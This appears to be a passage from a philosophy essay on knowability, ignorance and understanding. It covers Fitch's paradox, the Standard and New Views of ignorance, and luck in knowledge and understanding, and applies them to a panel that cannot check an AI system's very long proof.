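Psychologists have found some evidence that people recognise more than their answers show. University students tend to reject the inference "all vehicles have wheels; boats are vehicles; so boats have wheels", even though the conclusion follows from the premises. Yet they judge such inferences more slowly and less confidently than ordinary ones, and their skin conductance rises. Wim De Neys concludes that they detect the conflict between the logic and what they believe about boats, but usually answer according to the belief. Dummett could reply that slow answers are observable too. Even so, the finding counts against the idea that people understand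 no more than what they say and accept shows.

Raatikainen attacks the first part of the argument with Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, which is like the tiger example but has a different liquid in place of water. In 1750, before modern chemistry, speakers on the two planets would have given the same grounds for calling something "water", yet Putnam argued that they meant different things. If he was right, two people can use a word in the same way and mean different things by it, and competent speakers need not know the truth conditions of their sentences in the demanding way that Dummett assumed. Michael Devitt, who shares Putnam's general view, could ask questions about echidnas even when he knew next to nothing about them. But the less a speaker needs to know to use a word competently, the less overseers can infer from her competence about what she understands.

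### Fitch's proof

A short proof also challenges Dummett's view. It shows that if every truth can be known, then every truth is already known by someone. The logician Frederic Fitch published it in 1963, having received it in 1945 from an anonymous referee whom researchers later identified as Alonzo Church.

Let Kp mean that somebody knows p at some time. *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002) sets out the following steps, given here mostly in words.

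1. For every p, if p is true, then it is possible that Kp. (the principle)
2. p, and not Kp. (a truth that nobody ever knows)
3. So it is possible that K(p and not Kp). (from 1, applied to the whole of 2)
4. Suppose that K(p and not Kp).
5. Then Kp, and K(not Kp), because whoever knows both of two things knows each.
6. Then Kp, and not Kp, because knowledge is factive.
7. Line 6 is a contradiction, so the supposition in line 4 is false.
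8. Lines 4 to 7 used only logic and general facts about knowledge, so the supposition is necessarily false.
9. So it is not possible that K(p and not Kp), which contradicts line 3.
10. So, given the principle, there is no truth that nobody ever knows.
11. So, for every p, if p is true, then Kp.

Suppose it is true that an odd number of raindrops fell and that nobody ever knows this. Nobody could know that whole claim, because knowing the first half would make the second half false.

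Line 11 is absurd, so most people will conclude that the principle is false and that there are truths no one can know. Williamson calls the result an "embarrassment" for philosophers who overlooked a simple counterexample, and denies that it is a paradox. Others do find it paradoxical, because "someone could know any truth" seems a much weaker claim than "someone knows every truth", and the proof makes them equivalent.

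The proof also contains a claim that nobody could know but that people understand. To follow the step from line 4 to line 5, a reader has to see that the claim has two halves and what each half implies. It would be odd to say that she did this without understanding the claim.

### Ways to resist the proof

Robert Nozick denied that someone who knows two things together must know each of them, but Williamson and others have built versions of the proof without this assumption. In 1982 Williamson also pointed out that a defender of the principle can change the logic. In ordinary logic, "it is not the case that nobody knows p" implies that somebody knows p. Intuitionistic logic, which its supporters connect with the idea that mathematical truth depends on proof, does not in general allow the step from "not not p" to "p". The proof is still valid up to line 10, but line 11 no longer follows. It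 shows only that if p is true, then it is not the case that nobody ever knows p, which Dummett accepted. He could also consistently say that we do not know every truth, because in intuitionistic logic that does not imply that there is a particular truth we fail to know.

The raindrop example raises a problem for the intuitionist. In intuitionistic logic, line 10 still implies that a claim that nobody ever knows is not true. Nobody will ever know that the number was odd, so it was not odd. But nobody will ever know that it was not odd either, so it is not the case that it was not odd. These conclusions contradict each other. The intuitionist must therefore deny that any claim and its negation both remain forever unknown. She can say that we do not settle every question, but she cannot offer the raindrops as an example. Some philosophers accept such results as a consequence of tying truth to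 knowledge. That may be reasonable for mathematics, if mathematical truth is nothing more than proof, but it is much less plausible for claims about rain.

Dorothy Edgington keeps ordinary logic and weakens the principle. She requires only that if p is actually true, someone in some possible situation knows that p is true in the actual one. A person in a different possible history might then know that, in ours, an odd number of drops fell and nobody ever knew it. Williamson asks how such a person could think about our history in particular, since she has no contact with it and her word "actual" would refer to her own. Edgington answers that the person might share enough of our past, for example if the two histories divided only after the shower.

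Tennant limits the principle to claims that someone could know without contradiction, which he calls Cartesian. This excludes the claim in line 2, and critics have complained that avoiding the proof is the only reason to exclude it. Williamson tried to show that the limit does not help anyway. Suppose that there is a piece of Roman pottery at a certain spot and nobody ever knows it. Let n be the number of books on Williamson's desk. Then this claim is true: "there is pottery there, and if anyone ever knows that there is, n is even". Nobody ever knows about the pottery, and logicians count an "if" statement as true when its first part is false. If the claim is Cartesian, the limited principle implies that someone could know it. In that situation someone would know about the pottery, so n would be even. But a particular number cannot be even in one situation and odd in another, so n is even.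 The same argument with "odd" in place of "even" shows that n is odd, which is a contradiction. Tennant replies that one of the two claims was never Cartesian. If n is 13, for instance, knowing the first claim would imply that 13 is even.

Dummett later limited the principle to "basic" statements. This also excludes line 2, which joins two claims with "and". Tennant objects that this limit leaves out many complex statements that people can obviously know.

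Tennant defends his own limit mainly by arguing that Fitch's proof covers only truths that logic makes unknowable, whereas realists and their opponents disagree about whether other truths are unknowable too. He has a point, because the proof does not show that "an odd number of raindrops fell" is unknowable. Somebody could know it without contradiction. Any argument that this claim could be true but impossible to check has to come from the realist replies to Dummett.

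### Whether anyone can know that a question is unanswerable

An overseer who says that nobody could ever check a claim is making a strong claim. The philosopher C. S. Peirce collected examples of people who wrongly thought a question was beyond human reach. Auguste Comte said that nobody could ever learn what the stars are made of, but scientists found out almost at once. Legendre thought that a proposition about numbers was probably beyond the power of the human mind to prove, and the next writer on the subject gave six proofs. Nicholas Rescher argues more generally that we cannot identify a scientific question that will never be answered, because future science will use concepts that nobody has thought of yet.

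Raleigh's *What can we know about unanswerable questions?* builds on Rescher's discussion and proves two results about a question he calls QINS: is there a specific yes-or-no question about an empirical matter that we will never solve? "We" means every actual knower of any species at any time, and solving a question means knowing the answer. To answer yes, we must be able to say which question it is.

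The first result is that we will never know that QINS will never be solved. Suppose we did know this. QINS is itself a yes-or-no question about an empirical matter, the course of inquiry in our universe. We would therefore know that a specific question will never be solved, so we would know that the answer to QINS is yes. We would then have solved QINS, which contradicts the supposition.

The second result concerns QQINS, the question of whether we will ever solve QINS. Raleigh shows that we cannot know that we will never know that QINS will be solved. Raleigh again starts by supposing the opposite.

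1. We know that we will never know that QINS will be solved. (supposition)
2. We know that we will never know that QINS will not be solved. (the first result)
3. So we know that we will never know either answer to QQINS.
4. So we know of a specific question, QQINS, that it will never be solved.
5. So we know that the answer to QINS is yes, and QINS is solved.
6. So we know that QINS will be solved, which contradicts line 1.

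The step from line 5 to line 6 assumes that if we know the answer to QINS, we know that we know it. This assumption, the KK principle, fails in many models, but Raleigh thinks it is harmless here because "we" includes everyone who will ever know anything. Both results also assume that QINS and QQINS are genuine questions, unlike "how dense is phlogiston?", since phlogiston does not exist.

Neither result prevents an overseer from knowing that the raindrop question will never be answered. But if she knows this, she has also solved QINS, and Rescher would say she is too confident. In most cases she can say only that a claim is unverifiable in practice. The results do not apply to the panel's conjecture, because Raleigh leaves mathematical questions aside. Still, Legendre's mistake is a good reason for the panel not to call the conjecture unverifiable in principle.

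### Understanding a claim and understanding why it is true

If AI systems can understand anything, a system could understand the raindrop claim, that an odd number of drops fell, even though nobody, including the system, can know whether it is true. The system would need to know what would make the claim true, what follows from it and what would count as evidence for it. People can also understand the claim without knowing whether it is true.

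However, understanding a claim is different from understanding why it is true. Mathematicians have understood the conjecture for as long as it has been open, and any member of the panel could explain it to a clever schoolchild, but no one on the panel understands why it holds. If it is false, nobody ever will, because there is no reason why it holds. People can still understand a false claim, and they must understand it to find out that it is false.

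A climate scientist might work out why it rained in that region ten thousand years ago, but this would not help her understand why the number of raindrops was odd rather than even, if it was. If understanding why something is so requires knowing that it is so, which is disputed, then nobody can understand why an unknowable truth holds. A defender of the argument could use that premise to show that no system understands why the number of raindrops was odd. But she could not extend the conclusion to the proof case just because the panel cannot check the answer, since the system may know a claim that the panel cannot check.

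The panel should also be careful about what it counts as evidence. If the system restates the conjecture in several ways, correctly derives its consequences and describes what a counterexample would look like, that is good evidence that it understands what the conjecture says. But the panel could do all of this before it asked the system anything.

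## Whether lacking knowledge is the same as ignorance

Step 3 of the argument is that we are ignorant of whatever we do not know. This follows Williamson's maxim, which fits his view that believing is like trying to know. On this view, a belief that falls short of knowledge is a failed attempt to know and, as Carter explains, a kind of ignorance, even if the belief is true.

Williamson relied on the same contrast in his earlier work on vagueness. He argued that a word such as "heap" has a sharp boundary, so that at some point removing a single grain turns a heap into something else. He also argued that we are ignorant of where the boundary lies, and that nobody could find it. So when he calls people ignorant, he means only that they don't know, not that they could have done better. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2020), in *What Ignorance Could Not Be*, read him similarly and take ignorance, on his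 view, to be the absence of a mental state.

### True beliefs that are not knowledge

On the Standard View of ignorance, someone is ignorant that p if and only if she does not know that p. On the New View, she is ignorant that p if and only if she lacks a true belief that p. Peels and Blaauw, in *The Epistemic Dimensions of Ignorance*, note that most philosophers have assumed the Standard View and hardly any have defended it in detail. They also note intermediate positions, such as the view that ignorance is the lack of justified true belief.

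The main dispute is about people who are right by luck. Rik Peels, who defends the New View, imagines looking at his living-room clock, which has always worked, and believing that it is three o'clock. He is right, but the clock stopped exactly a day ago. He doesn't know that it is three, yet it seems wrong to call him ignorant of that fact.

This case alone would not establish the New View, because his belief is justified. Peels therefore adds Jim, a truck driver from Miami who believes, against all the evidence, that he will be the next president of the United States. Jim infers that the next president lives in Miami. He is right, because the next president will be a congresswoman from Miami whom he has never heard of. Peels thinks that Jim is not ignorant of where the next president lives. If people are not ignorant when their belief is true by luck, whether it is well supported or baseless,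 it is hard to see why they would be ignorant when a true belief has some support in between.

Many readers will hesitate over Jim. Peels suggests they are thinking of the many related things Jim is ignorant of, such as who the next president will be. Le Morvan (2013) replies in *Why the Standard View of Ignorance Prevails* that the argument assumes its conclusion, since anyone who accepts the Standard View will say both men are ignorant.

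Le Morvan also suspects that the argument conflates two kinds of ignorance. Propositional ignorance is ignorance of a proposition itself and of what would make it true. Factive ignorance is ignorance that the proposition is true. His two-year-old son was propositionally ignorant of the claim that 21 is divisible by 7. Le Morvan understood the claim that every odd number greater than 7 is the sum of three odd primes, but he did not know whether it was true, so he was only factively ignorant. The panel is in the same position with its conjecture. Jim also has the thought about the next president in mind, and Le Morvan thinks this is why Jim seems not to be ignorant.

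Peels answers that he meant factive ignorance and that we don't need the other kind. He had never considered whether ducks are smaller than leopards until he wrote his paper, but he had understood the words for years, and he can't think of anything about the claim that he could have been ignorant of, except perhaps its truth. The distinction still helps separate people who understand a conjecture from people who know it is true. But once Peels has said which kind he means, the distinction no longer explains away his judgement about Jim.

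Le Morvan's better argument uses an example from mathematics. In 1695 a man trips and suffers brain damage that makes him believe Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Nobody proved the theorem for another three hundred years. On the New View, the man stopped being ignorant that the theorem is true as soon as the injury made him believe it. A reviewer of Le Morvan's paper was willing to accept this, and suggested that the man was still ignorant of why the theorem is true and how to prove it. That position is consistent, but it means that someone can very easily stop being ignorant of a truth, since believing it by accident is enough.

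Le Morvan also objects to the New View by comparing two men, Adam and Bert. Adam reasons sloppily and believes almost anything, while Bert weighs his evidence. Adam probably ends up with more true beliefs, so on the New View he is ignorant of fewer truths. In a reply that Le Morvan quotes, Peels says that Adam also picks up false beliefs, which may leave him more deeply ignorant even if he is ignorant of fewer things. Le Morvan answers that it is still implausible that Adam's sloppiness reduces his ignorance at all. An overseer who accepted every answer an AI system gave her would be much like Adam, and few people would recommend this as a way to become less ignorant.

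The two sides also disagree about falsehoods. If Sam wrongly believes that a Canadian robbed him, is he ignorant that a Canadian robbed him? Write Bp for "Sam believes that p". The New View could mean either of two things:

- (a) Sam is ignorant that p if and only if either p is false or not Bp.
- (b) Sam is ignorant that p if and only if p is true and not Bp.

(a) and (b) differ only when p is false, in which case (a) implies that everyone is ignorant that p and (b) implies that nobody is. Peels accepts (b) because he thinks we can be ignorant only of truths. Le Morvan objects that the absence of true belief should cover every case in which true belief is missing, as (a) does. Ordinary usage supports Peels, since "Sam was ignorant that a Canadian robbed him" suggests that a Canadian did rob him. But Peels and Le Morvan agree that Sam is ignorant of the truth, which is that no Canadian robbed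 him, and step 3 requires only that.

### The argument from excuses

Peels also gives an argument that relies less on how we use the word "ignorance". Suppose the director of a demolition company destroys an old barn that is a historical monument. If she blamelessly believed it was not a monument, or blamelessly never thought about it, she is not to blame. If she left the question open but thought the barn was probably not a monument, she is partly to blame. If she believed it was a monument, she is fully to blame, whether she knew it or was right by luck. Philosophers since Aristotle have held that blameless ignorance always excuses at least in part. Because a lucky true belief does not excuse at all, Peels concludes that it is not ignorance.

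Le Morvan replies that ignorance excuses only those actions to which it is relevant. The director's ignorance about the barn would not excuse her for assassinating a president. This is true, but he counts ignorance as relevant to an action only if it excuses the action, so his principle is close to a tautology. A defender of the Standard View could instead say that ignorance excuses people by hiding from them a reason to act differently. A director who is right by luck still believes that the barn is a monument, so the reason is not hidden from her. That would explain why her ignorance is no excuse without showing that she isn't ignorant.

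### Ignorance as a failing

Some philosophers think both views leave out something negative about ignorance. In *Ignorance and Inquiry*, Pritchard (2021) gives three kinds of example in which people lack both knowledge and true belief but do not seem ignorant.

- Some truths are pointless, such as the number of grains of sand on a beach. Someone who cares about the truth has better things to find out.
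- Some truths are beyond our practical reach, such as what Caesar ate for breakfast on the day he crossed the Rubicon, if nobody wrote it down.
- Some truths are unknowable because of how the world is. Quantum physics seems to imply that nobody can know precisely both where a particle is and what its momentum is.

Pritchard concludes that ignorance involves an intellectual failing as well as a lack of knowledge. The failing can be in how someone inquired or in her not inquiring at all. Someone in the distant past who believed that the earth was flat was not ignorant, because she had no way of finding out that it wasn't, but an adult from today who went back in time and believed the same thing would be ignorant. Not caring about truths that matter does not stop someone from being ignorant of them.

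In *On Being Ignorant*, Meylan and Reuter (2025) give the general form of such accounts, on which a person is ignorant of a fact if and only if she ought to be in a certain state, such as knowledge or true belief, but is not. They mention another of Pritchard's examples, a prosecutor who receives a file meant for the defence and returns it unopened. She does not know what is in it, and she ought not to. Meylan (2020) traced the badness of ignorance to a vice that Quassim Cassam calls epistemic insouciance, roughly a lack of concern for the facts. Meylan and Reuter instead trace it to our expectation that the person should know.

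Their evidence includes a study of Reddit comments. People tend to use "and" to join adjectives of similar tone, so the researchers collected phrases such as "arrogant and ignorant of" and scored the accompanying adjectives from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). The average was −0.26 in 1,626 comments with "ignorant of", compared with −0.14 in 1,748 comments with "unaware of". "Selfish", "lazy" and "rude" were among the twenty adjectives that most often accompanied "ignorant".

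The difference is modest, and people who write "arrogant and ignorant of" are already criticising somebody. A defender of the Standard View can say that calling people ignorant often suggests a criticism that isn't part of the word's meaning. After two further studies, Meylan and Reuter themselves conclude that the word has two senses, one that implies a failing and one that does not. This seems the most sensible position, and it allows Williamson to say that we are ignorant of where heaps end without blaming anyone.

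Berit Brogaard, whose argument Peels and Blaauw summarise, objects to the Standard View for a different reason. She thinks "is ignorant of" means something like "is not knowledgeable about" and comes in degrees. A historian who knows a great deal about Rome but has a few dates wrong is not ignorant of Roman history. If Brogaard is right, not knowing one answer in number theory does not make someone ignorant of number theory.

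### Bowling balls and houses

Both main views also have trouble with objects. Kubyshkina and Petrolo develop an argument from the philosopher Daniel DeNicola.

1. It is not the case that a bowling ball knows that p.
2. Anything that does not know that p is ignorant that p. (the Standard View)
3. So a bowling ball is ignorant that p.

The same argument works against the New View if we replace "knows" with "has a true belief". Kubyshkina and Petrolo conclude that each view gives a necessary condition for ignorance but not a sufficient one. Defenders of the Standard View would not accept that the New View's condition is necessary, since they think a person can have a true belief, as Jim does, and still be ignorant.

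One could reply, in the spirit of Williamson, that a bowling ball is ignorant but there is no point in saying so. Kubyshkina and Petrolo answer that this kind of reply could save any definition from any counterexample. In 1963 Edmund Gettier refuted the definition of knowledge as justified true belief with cases like that of a man who reads the correct time from a stopped clock. Nobody thinks a defender could have saved the definition by saying that the man does know the time but there is no point in mentioning it.

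Carter avoids the problem by restricting the maxim to those capable of at least belief, so that lacking knowledge is ignorance for them but not for houses or the dead. If belief is an attempt at knowledge, a person can be ignorant of something she has never thought about, because she could have attempted to know it, while a house can't attempt to know anything.

Kubyshkina and Petrolo consider a similar restriction and object that it makes sense only if ignorance is a mental state, which they think it cannot be. A person has to grasp a proposition to be in a mental state about it, but people are ignorant of many propositions they cannot grasp. For example, Confucius had no idea of Spain or the World Cup, so he could not have wondered whether Spain would win it in 2010.

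The objection doesn't seem to work against Carter's version. Only people who could have a job can be unemployed, but unemployment is still just the lack of a job. In the same way, ignorance could be just the lack of knowledge, even if we attribute it only to believers. Carter's wording requires that someone be capable of belief, and Confucius had plenty of beliefs.

### Five cases

The table below gives verdicts on whether the person or thing in each of five cases is ignorant of the true answer to some question. The first two columns of verdicts include Carter's restriction.

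| Case | Standard View | New View | Normative accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true belief held by luck | Ignorant | Not ignorant | Ignorant if the missing state is knowledge and she ought to have it |
| A false belief | Ignorant | Ignorant | Ignorant if she ought to have got it right |
| A question considered and left open | Ignorant | Ignorant | Ignorant if she ought to have settled it |
| A question never considered | Ignorant | Ignorant | Ignorant if she ought to know the answer |
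| A thing incapable of belief | Not ignorant | Not ignorant | Not ignorant |

The fourth row has exceptions. As Peels points out, we would normally say that people believe they are less than fifty feet tall, although very few have ever considered it. If they believe it, they are not ignorant of it on the New View, and if they know it, they are not ignorant of it on the Standard View either.

On the normative view, whether someone with a luckily true belief is ignorant depends on what inquiry aims at. If it aims at knowledge, Pritchard can say that the man with the stopped clock is not ignorant, because he did nothing wrong, but that Jim is. If it aims at truth, Jim seems to have achieved it, although he will have related false beliefs that show his failing. Pritchard also suggests that people who value the truth want their beliefs to be in contact with reality, and Jim's belief merely happens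 to match it. Jim could then be ignorant even if inquiry aims at truth.

### The system and the panel

Assume for now that the panel's system can have beliefs. Suppose the conjecture is true, but the argument has a gap on page 19,000 that the system missed. The system believes the right answer by luck, so it is ignorant on the Standard View but not on the New View. On a normative account that requires knowledge, it is ignorant if it ought to have found the gap, which we might well expect of a system that offers a proof.

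If the argument is sound and the system believes the conjecture because of it, the system presumably knows the conjecture is true and is not ignorant on any of these views, even if the panel cannot check. If the conjecture is false, the system is ignorant of the true answer on both main views.

If an AI system cannot have beliefs at all, then, like the bowling ball, it is not ignorant of anything. It may still fail to understand, but nobody could show this by calling it ignorant. So a critic who thinks AI systems are mere machinery cannot rely on step 3.

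Before asking the system, the panel had considered the conjecture and suspended judgement. On both main views they were ignorant of whether it was true, but on Pritchard's account they probably weren't, because generations of mathematicians had failed to settle it and the panel were not at fault. The same verdicts apply if they still suspend judgement after reading what they can of the 30,000 pages.

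Suppose instead that one member believes the conjecture because she trusts the system's output. If the conjecture is true and her trust is good enough to give her knowledge, she is no longer ignorant on any view. If it is true but the argument has a gap, she is probably right by luck, and so ignorant on the Standard View but not on the New View. On a normative account, the question would be whether forty short proofs gave her good enough reason to trust the system with a far longer one. If the conjecture is false, both main views make her ignorant of the true answer. Both also make a colleague who has never heard of the conjecture ignorant of it, but not the cabinet that holds the printout.

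On the Standard View, step 3 is true by definition for anything capable of belief. But step 4, that whoever is ignorant of a matter does not understand it, then means that nobody understands a matter without knowing the answer, and that claim needs a separate defence. On the New View, step 4 is much easier to accept, because someone who doesn't even believe the conjecture is true hardly understands why it is true. However, step 3 is false on this view, since a lucky true belief is neither knowledge nor ignorance. The argument can look stronger than it is to someone who reads step 3 on the Standard View and step 4 on the New View.

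### Whether knowledge always cures ignorance

Step 4 goes from ignorance to a lack of understanding. Carter argues that if understanding is more than knowledge, it is a mistake to infer the reverse, that anyone who doesn't understand something is ignorant of it. The reverse inference is tempting because a student who doesn't understand basic algebra, for example, certainly seems ignorant.

If understanding requires grasp as well as knowledge of the facts, we might say that people are ignorant when they lack either one. But if people who lack grasp are ignorant only when they also lack some of the relevant knowledge, the missing knowledge already explains their ignorance. Otherwise, we have to call some people ignorant even though they know everything there is to know about the subject.

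Another option is to distinguish ignorance of facts from ignorance of whole subjects, and to say that only understanding removes the second. Carter rejects this because of what he calls the antidote principle: necessarily, a person can overcome any state of ignorance by acquiring knowledge. Ignorance that no knowledge could remove would be like a disease that persisted in a patient who had the cure. Carter allows that we sometimes call people ignorant because of bad habits or poor abilities, which may take training to correct, but he thinks this is a different use of the word.

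Carter's principle is plausible, and it does not favour either main view, since anyone who knows something also has a true belief about it. But a philosopher who thinks people can be ignorant of whole subjects can say that understanding removes that ignorance. Pritchard thinks he could learn truths about advanced quantum physics from textbooks but has no feasible way to understand it, and he allows that ignorance might be a lack of understanding that reveals a failing of inquiry. Carter's principle rules that out, and someone who finds it natural to call the student ignorant of algebra may take this as a reason to doubt the principle.

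Carter's example of someone who lacks understanding but not knowledge is the pupil in a Lewis Carroll story. The pupil accepts the premises of an argument and accepts that the conclusion follows, but never draws it. Carter calls the pupil seriously impoverished but not ignorant. The example is awkward because the pupil does not know a conclusion he never accepts, so he is ignorant of at least one thing.

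The panel could provide a better example. Suppose a Lean version of the argument appears, and the panel come to know every line of it, including the last, but still can't see how the lines fit together to prove the conjecture. If they know all the relevant facts, then on Carter's account they are not ignorant of why the conjecture is true, even though they do not understand why. A critic will say that they must be missing facts about which lemmas depend on which and why the proof would fail without them. If learning those facts would be enough for the panel to understand, their problem was ignorance, and understanding looks like a kind of knowledge.

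## Whether understanding requires knowledge

On the Standard View of ignorance, step 4 means that nobody understands a matter without knowing it. A counterexample would be someone who understands why something is so but does not know it. A student who knows every fact in her textbook but understands none of it is not a counterexample, because step 4 does not require knowledge to be enough for understanding.

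Philosophers of science have mostly assumed that understanding requires knowledge. Peter Lipton, for example, wrote that understanding is "simply more knowledge: knowledge of causes". Grimm (2006) observes in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* that nearly every major epistemologist who has thought seriously about the matter disagrees, though he sides with Lipton.

### Understanding as a kind of knowledge

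Paulina Sliwa has defended the simplest view, on which a person understands why something is so if and only if she knows why it is so. *Is Understanding Reducible?* presents a problem for it. Suppose a very reliable fire officer tells a woman that her house burned down because of faulty wiring. An electrician then walks through the ruins and works this out for himself. Both know why the house burned down, but the electrician seems to understand it better.

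Sliwa's more developed view is that a person's understanding consists in a whole body of connected knowledge. The electrician understands more because he knows more, for instance about how wires become faulty and why houses catch fire. She compares this to the view that a person's experiences consist in complex physical states.

Grimm thinks that accumulating beliefs is not enough for understanding. He imagines taking his car to a garage because its gauges are dead. The mechanic tells him that the ignition switch is bad, so he has an excellent reason to believe that the switch caused the problem, but he can't see how it could. The same thing can happen in mathematics. A pupil can believe a teacher who says that a proof works because one number is divisible by another, and believe every further explanation, without seeing how the theorem depends on any of it. The panel would be in the pupil's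 position if the system told them that the conjecture holds because of a lemma on page 12,000.

The pupil lacks grasp. Following the philosopher James Woodward, Grimm suggests that grasp is the ability to say what would have happened if things had been different. He still counts understanding as knowledge, because some knowledge involves more than accepting a claim. A child who believes that 2 + 2 = 4 on her teacher's word knows it, but not in the same way as someone who sees that it must be true. On this view, understanding is knowledge that includes grasp, and step 4 is true.

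Kelp (2017), in *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding*, begins his discussion of objectual understanding with the ideal case. He holds that someone has maximal understanding of a phenomenon if her knowledge of it is fully comprehensive and maximally well-connected. Her knowledge is fully comprehensive if she knows everything there is to know about the phenomenon. This isn't enough by itself, because she could have learned each fact from a different person and never put them together. Her knowledge is maximally well-connected if she bases some beliefs on others in a way that reflects what she knows about which truths explain or support which.

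Everyone else understands a phenomenon to the degree that they approach this ideal. Kelp does not think we can measure the distance by counting facts, because one person's understanding may be broad and another's deep. But he gives a condition that is enough for one person to understand better than another. For a person A and a phenomenon P, let β(A, P) be A's beliefs about P, κ(A, P) the knowledge of P that affects how well A understands it, and γ(A, P) the grounding relations among the things A knows about P. Then A₁ understands P better than A₂ if all of these hold:

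- β(A₂, P) ⊆ β(A₁, P), so A₁ has every belief that A₂ has;
- κ(A₂, P) ⊂ κ(A₁, P), so A₁ knows everything that A₂ knows and something more;
- γ(A₂, P) ⊆ γ(A₁, P), so A₁ has every connection that A₂ has.

Kelp applies this to a biologist who has carefully researched a phenomenon and a sect founder who has made up a theory of it to suit his own interests. By coincidence, the two have exactly the same beliefs. The biologist's beliefs are knowledge and some of the founder's are not, so the biologist understands the phenomenon better. In the same way, if two AI systems printed the same 30,000 pages, one because it had worked through the argument and the other by a fluke, Kelp would say the first understood the matter better, even though the panel could not tell the printouts apart.

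Kelp holds that whether someone simply "understands" a phenomenon depends on context. They must be close enough to the ideal that they would be likely to succeed at whatever tasks the context determines, given the necessary skills and favourable conditions. Primary school teachers can correctly say that an eight-year-old understands human evolution, while a committee hiring a biology professor can correctly deny it. Comparisons don't depend on context in this way, so a biology professor understands evolution better than the child whoever is talking.

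*Is Understanding Reducible?* objects that people understand things partly through beliefs that fall short of knowledge. A historian's understanding of why the Roman Empire collapsed depends on a vast number of beliefs and assumptions, some inferred and others taken from sources of varying reliability. It is hard to believe that all of them count as knowledge. But if understanding consists only of knowledge, those that don't count add nothing to her understanding. A defender of that view could reply that a true belief still brings her closer to ideal understanding than no belief at all. But the defender would then be conceding that something other than knowledge can improve her understanding, which contradicts the view.

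### The Comanche book and the fire officer

Jonathan Kvanvig thinks that luck can rule out knowledge without ruling out understanding. In his best-known example, someone reads in a history book why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America from the late seventeenth century to the late nineteenth. What she reads is true, she sees how the facts fit together, and she can answer any question about them from memory. But most other books on the subject are full of errors, and she had no reason to choose this one. Kvanvig says that she does not know what she has read, because she could so easily have picked up a bad book. He thinks that she still understands it, because her beliefs are true and she sees how they fit together, however she came by them.

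According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pritchard thinks the example could involve either of two kinds of luck. With intervening luck, something goes wrong between the believer and the fact, but the belief is still true by coincidence. For example, a man sees a sheep-shaped rock and concludes that there is a sheep in the field, and there happens to be one behind the rock. With environmental luck, nothing goes wrong but something easily could have. For example, a driver sees a real barn and believes it is a barn, unaware that every other "barn" in the district is a painted front.

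Pritchard returns to the burned house to separate the two. Suppose the owner asks a genuine fire officer, who correctly tells her that faulty wiring caused the fire. Everyone else at the scene is wearing a fire officer's costume and would have made up an answer. Because the officer is genuine, the case involves no intervening luck but plenty of environmental luck. Pritchard says the owner understands why her house burned down but does not know why it did.

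Suppose instead that the other people at the scene are genuine officers, and she happens to ask the only impostor, whose invented story turns out to be right. The luck is now intervening rather than environmental, and Pritchard denies that people can get understanding this way. So he agrees with Kvanvig about the Comanche reader if her book is real scholarship on a shelf of bad books, but not if it is a collection of rumours that happen to be true.

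Grimm thinks that in all these cases knowledge and understanding are either both present or both absent. If a book's author drew his conclusions from a single example or made them up, he does not understand why the Comanche dominated the plains, even if every word he wrote is true. His readers can hardly get from him an understanding that he lacks. Grimm also considers a book that lightning created out of swamp matter. Its readers might understand how some possible tribe could have dominated some possible plains, but they would need a firmer connection to the real Comanche to understand the Comanche themselves.

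Grimm argues that someone who reads the one good book among bad ones may know as well as understand. He borrows an example from John Hawthorne in which six children look up the capital of Austria in six different books, five of which are wrong. If we ask people which child knows the capital, they tend to pick the one whose book gives Vienna rather than answer that none of them does. They are much less willing to say this if all six authors used a Ouija board, and also less willing if the lucky child has already read and believed twenty books of falsehoods about capitals. Grimm thinks that we become just as reluctant to say that someone in this position understands. Kelp makes a similar point about a father who chooses a school for its attractive building, when it happens to be the only one in the area that teaches evolution rather than creationism. His daughter can surely come to know things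 about the origin of species there.

Grimm's hardest case for Pritchard involves a blacksmith. Becky sees him hit a chestnut on an anvil, and the chestnut shatters. She concludes that the blow broke it, and she is right. But the blacksmith usually heats the anvil so that the chestnuts explode by themselves, and he times his hammer to touch each one as it explodes. Today he forgot to heat the anvil. Becky would have been wrong on almost any other day, and Grimm says she neither knows nor understands why the chestnut shattered. Her perception was accurate, so this looks like environmental luck, and Pritchard would presumably have to say she understands.

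Either kind of luck could affect the panel's system. Suppose it took one lemma from a database of published results. If someone made up the entry and it happened to be true, the luck is intervening, and only Kvanvig would say the system could still understand why the conjecture holds. If the database is excellent but the other nine the system might have searched are full of errors, the luck is environmental. Pritchard would say the system understands but does not know, while Grimm would expect it to have both understanding and knowledge or neither. The panel could not tell from the 30,000 pages which of these had happened.

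### What people say about lucky cases

Kvanvig and Grimm both appeal to what seems true of their examples, so it matters how those examples seem to other people. Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo's *Folk Attributions of Understanding* reports five experiments with American adults recruited online.

In the first study, 154 people each read one of four versions of the blacksmith story. Becky has an ordinary true belief in one version and a false belief in another. The third version is Grimm's lucky case. In the fourth, Becky has eaten a hallucinogenic plant, and her hallucination happens to match what is in front of her. Each participant then rated their agreement with either "Becky knows why the chestnut exploded" or "Becky understands why the chestnut exploded" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

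Ratings for Grimm's lucky case were high and did not differ significantly from those for the ordinary true belief. Ratings for the hallucination were near the middle of the scale, and those for the false belief were much lower. Ratings for "knows" and "understands" did not differ significantly in any of the four versions. In the second experiment, 46 people answered both questions about the two lucky versions, and their answers again matched. In a variant with "that" in place of "why", the averages were 6.62 for "knows" and 6.50 for "understands" in Grimm's case, and 4.22 and 4.33 for the hallucination.

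The other experiments used examples closer to Kvanvig's. Eighty people read about a man who either learned physics in the usual way or came into existence, fully informed, when lightning struck a swamp. Ratings of his knowledge and understanding were only slightly lower in the swamp version, by about the same amount for each. Another 82 people read about a woman who learned about the Comanche from a reliable book, which in one version was the only reliable one on the shelf. The unreliable books around it made no significant difference to the ratings. When the author had instead hallucinated the whole history and happened to get it right, 98 participants gave lower ratings for knowing why, understanding why and understanding the history, but the drop for "knows the history" was not significant.

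Wilkenfeld and colleagues conclude that people's use of "knows" and "understands" largely fits Grimm's view that knowledge and understanding go together. Contrary to what Kvanvig would predict, they found no case in which luck counted more against "knows" than against "understands". But most participants disagreed with Grimm about Becky, since they thought she both knew and understood.

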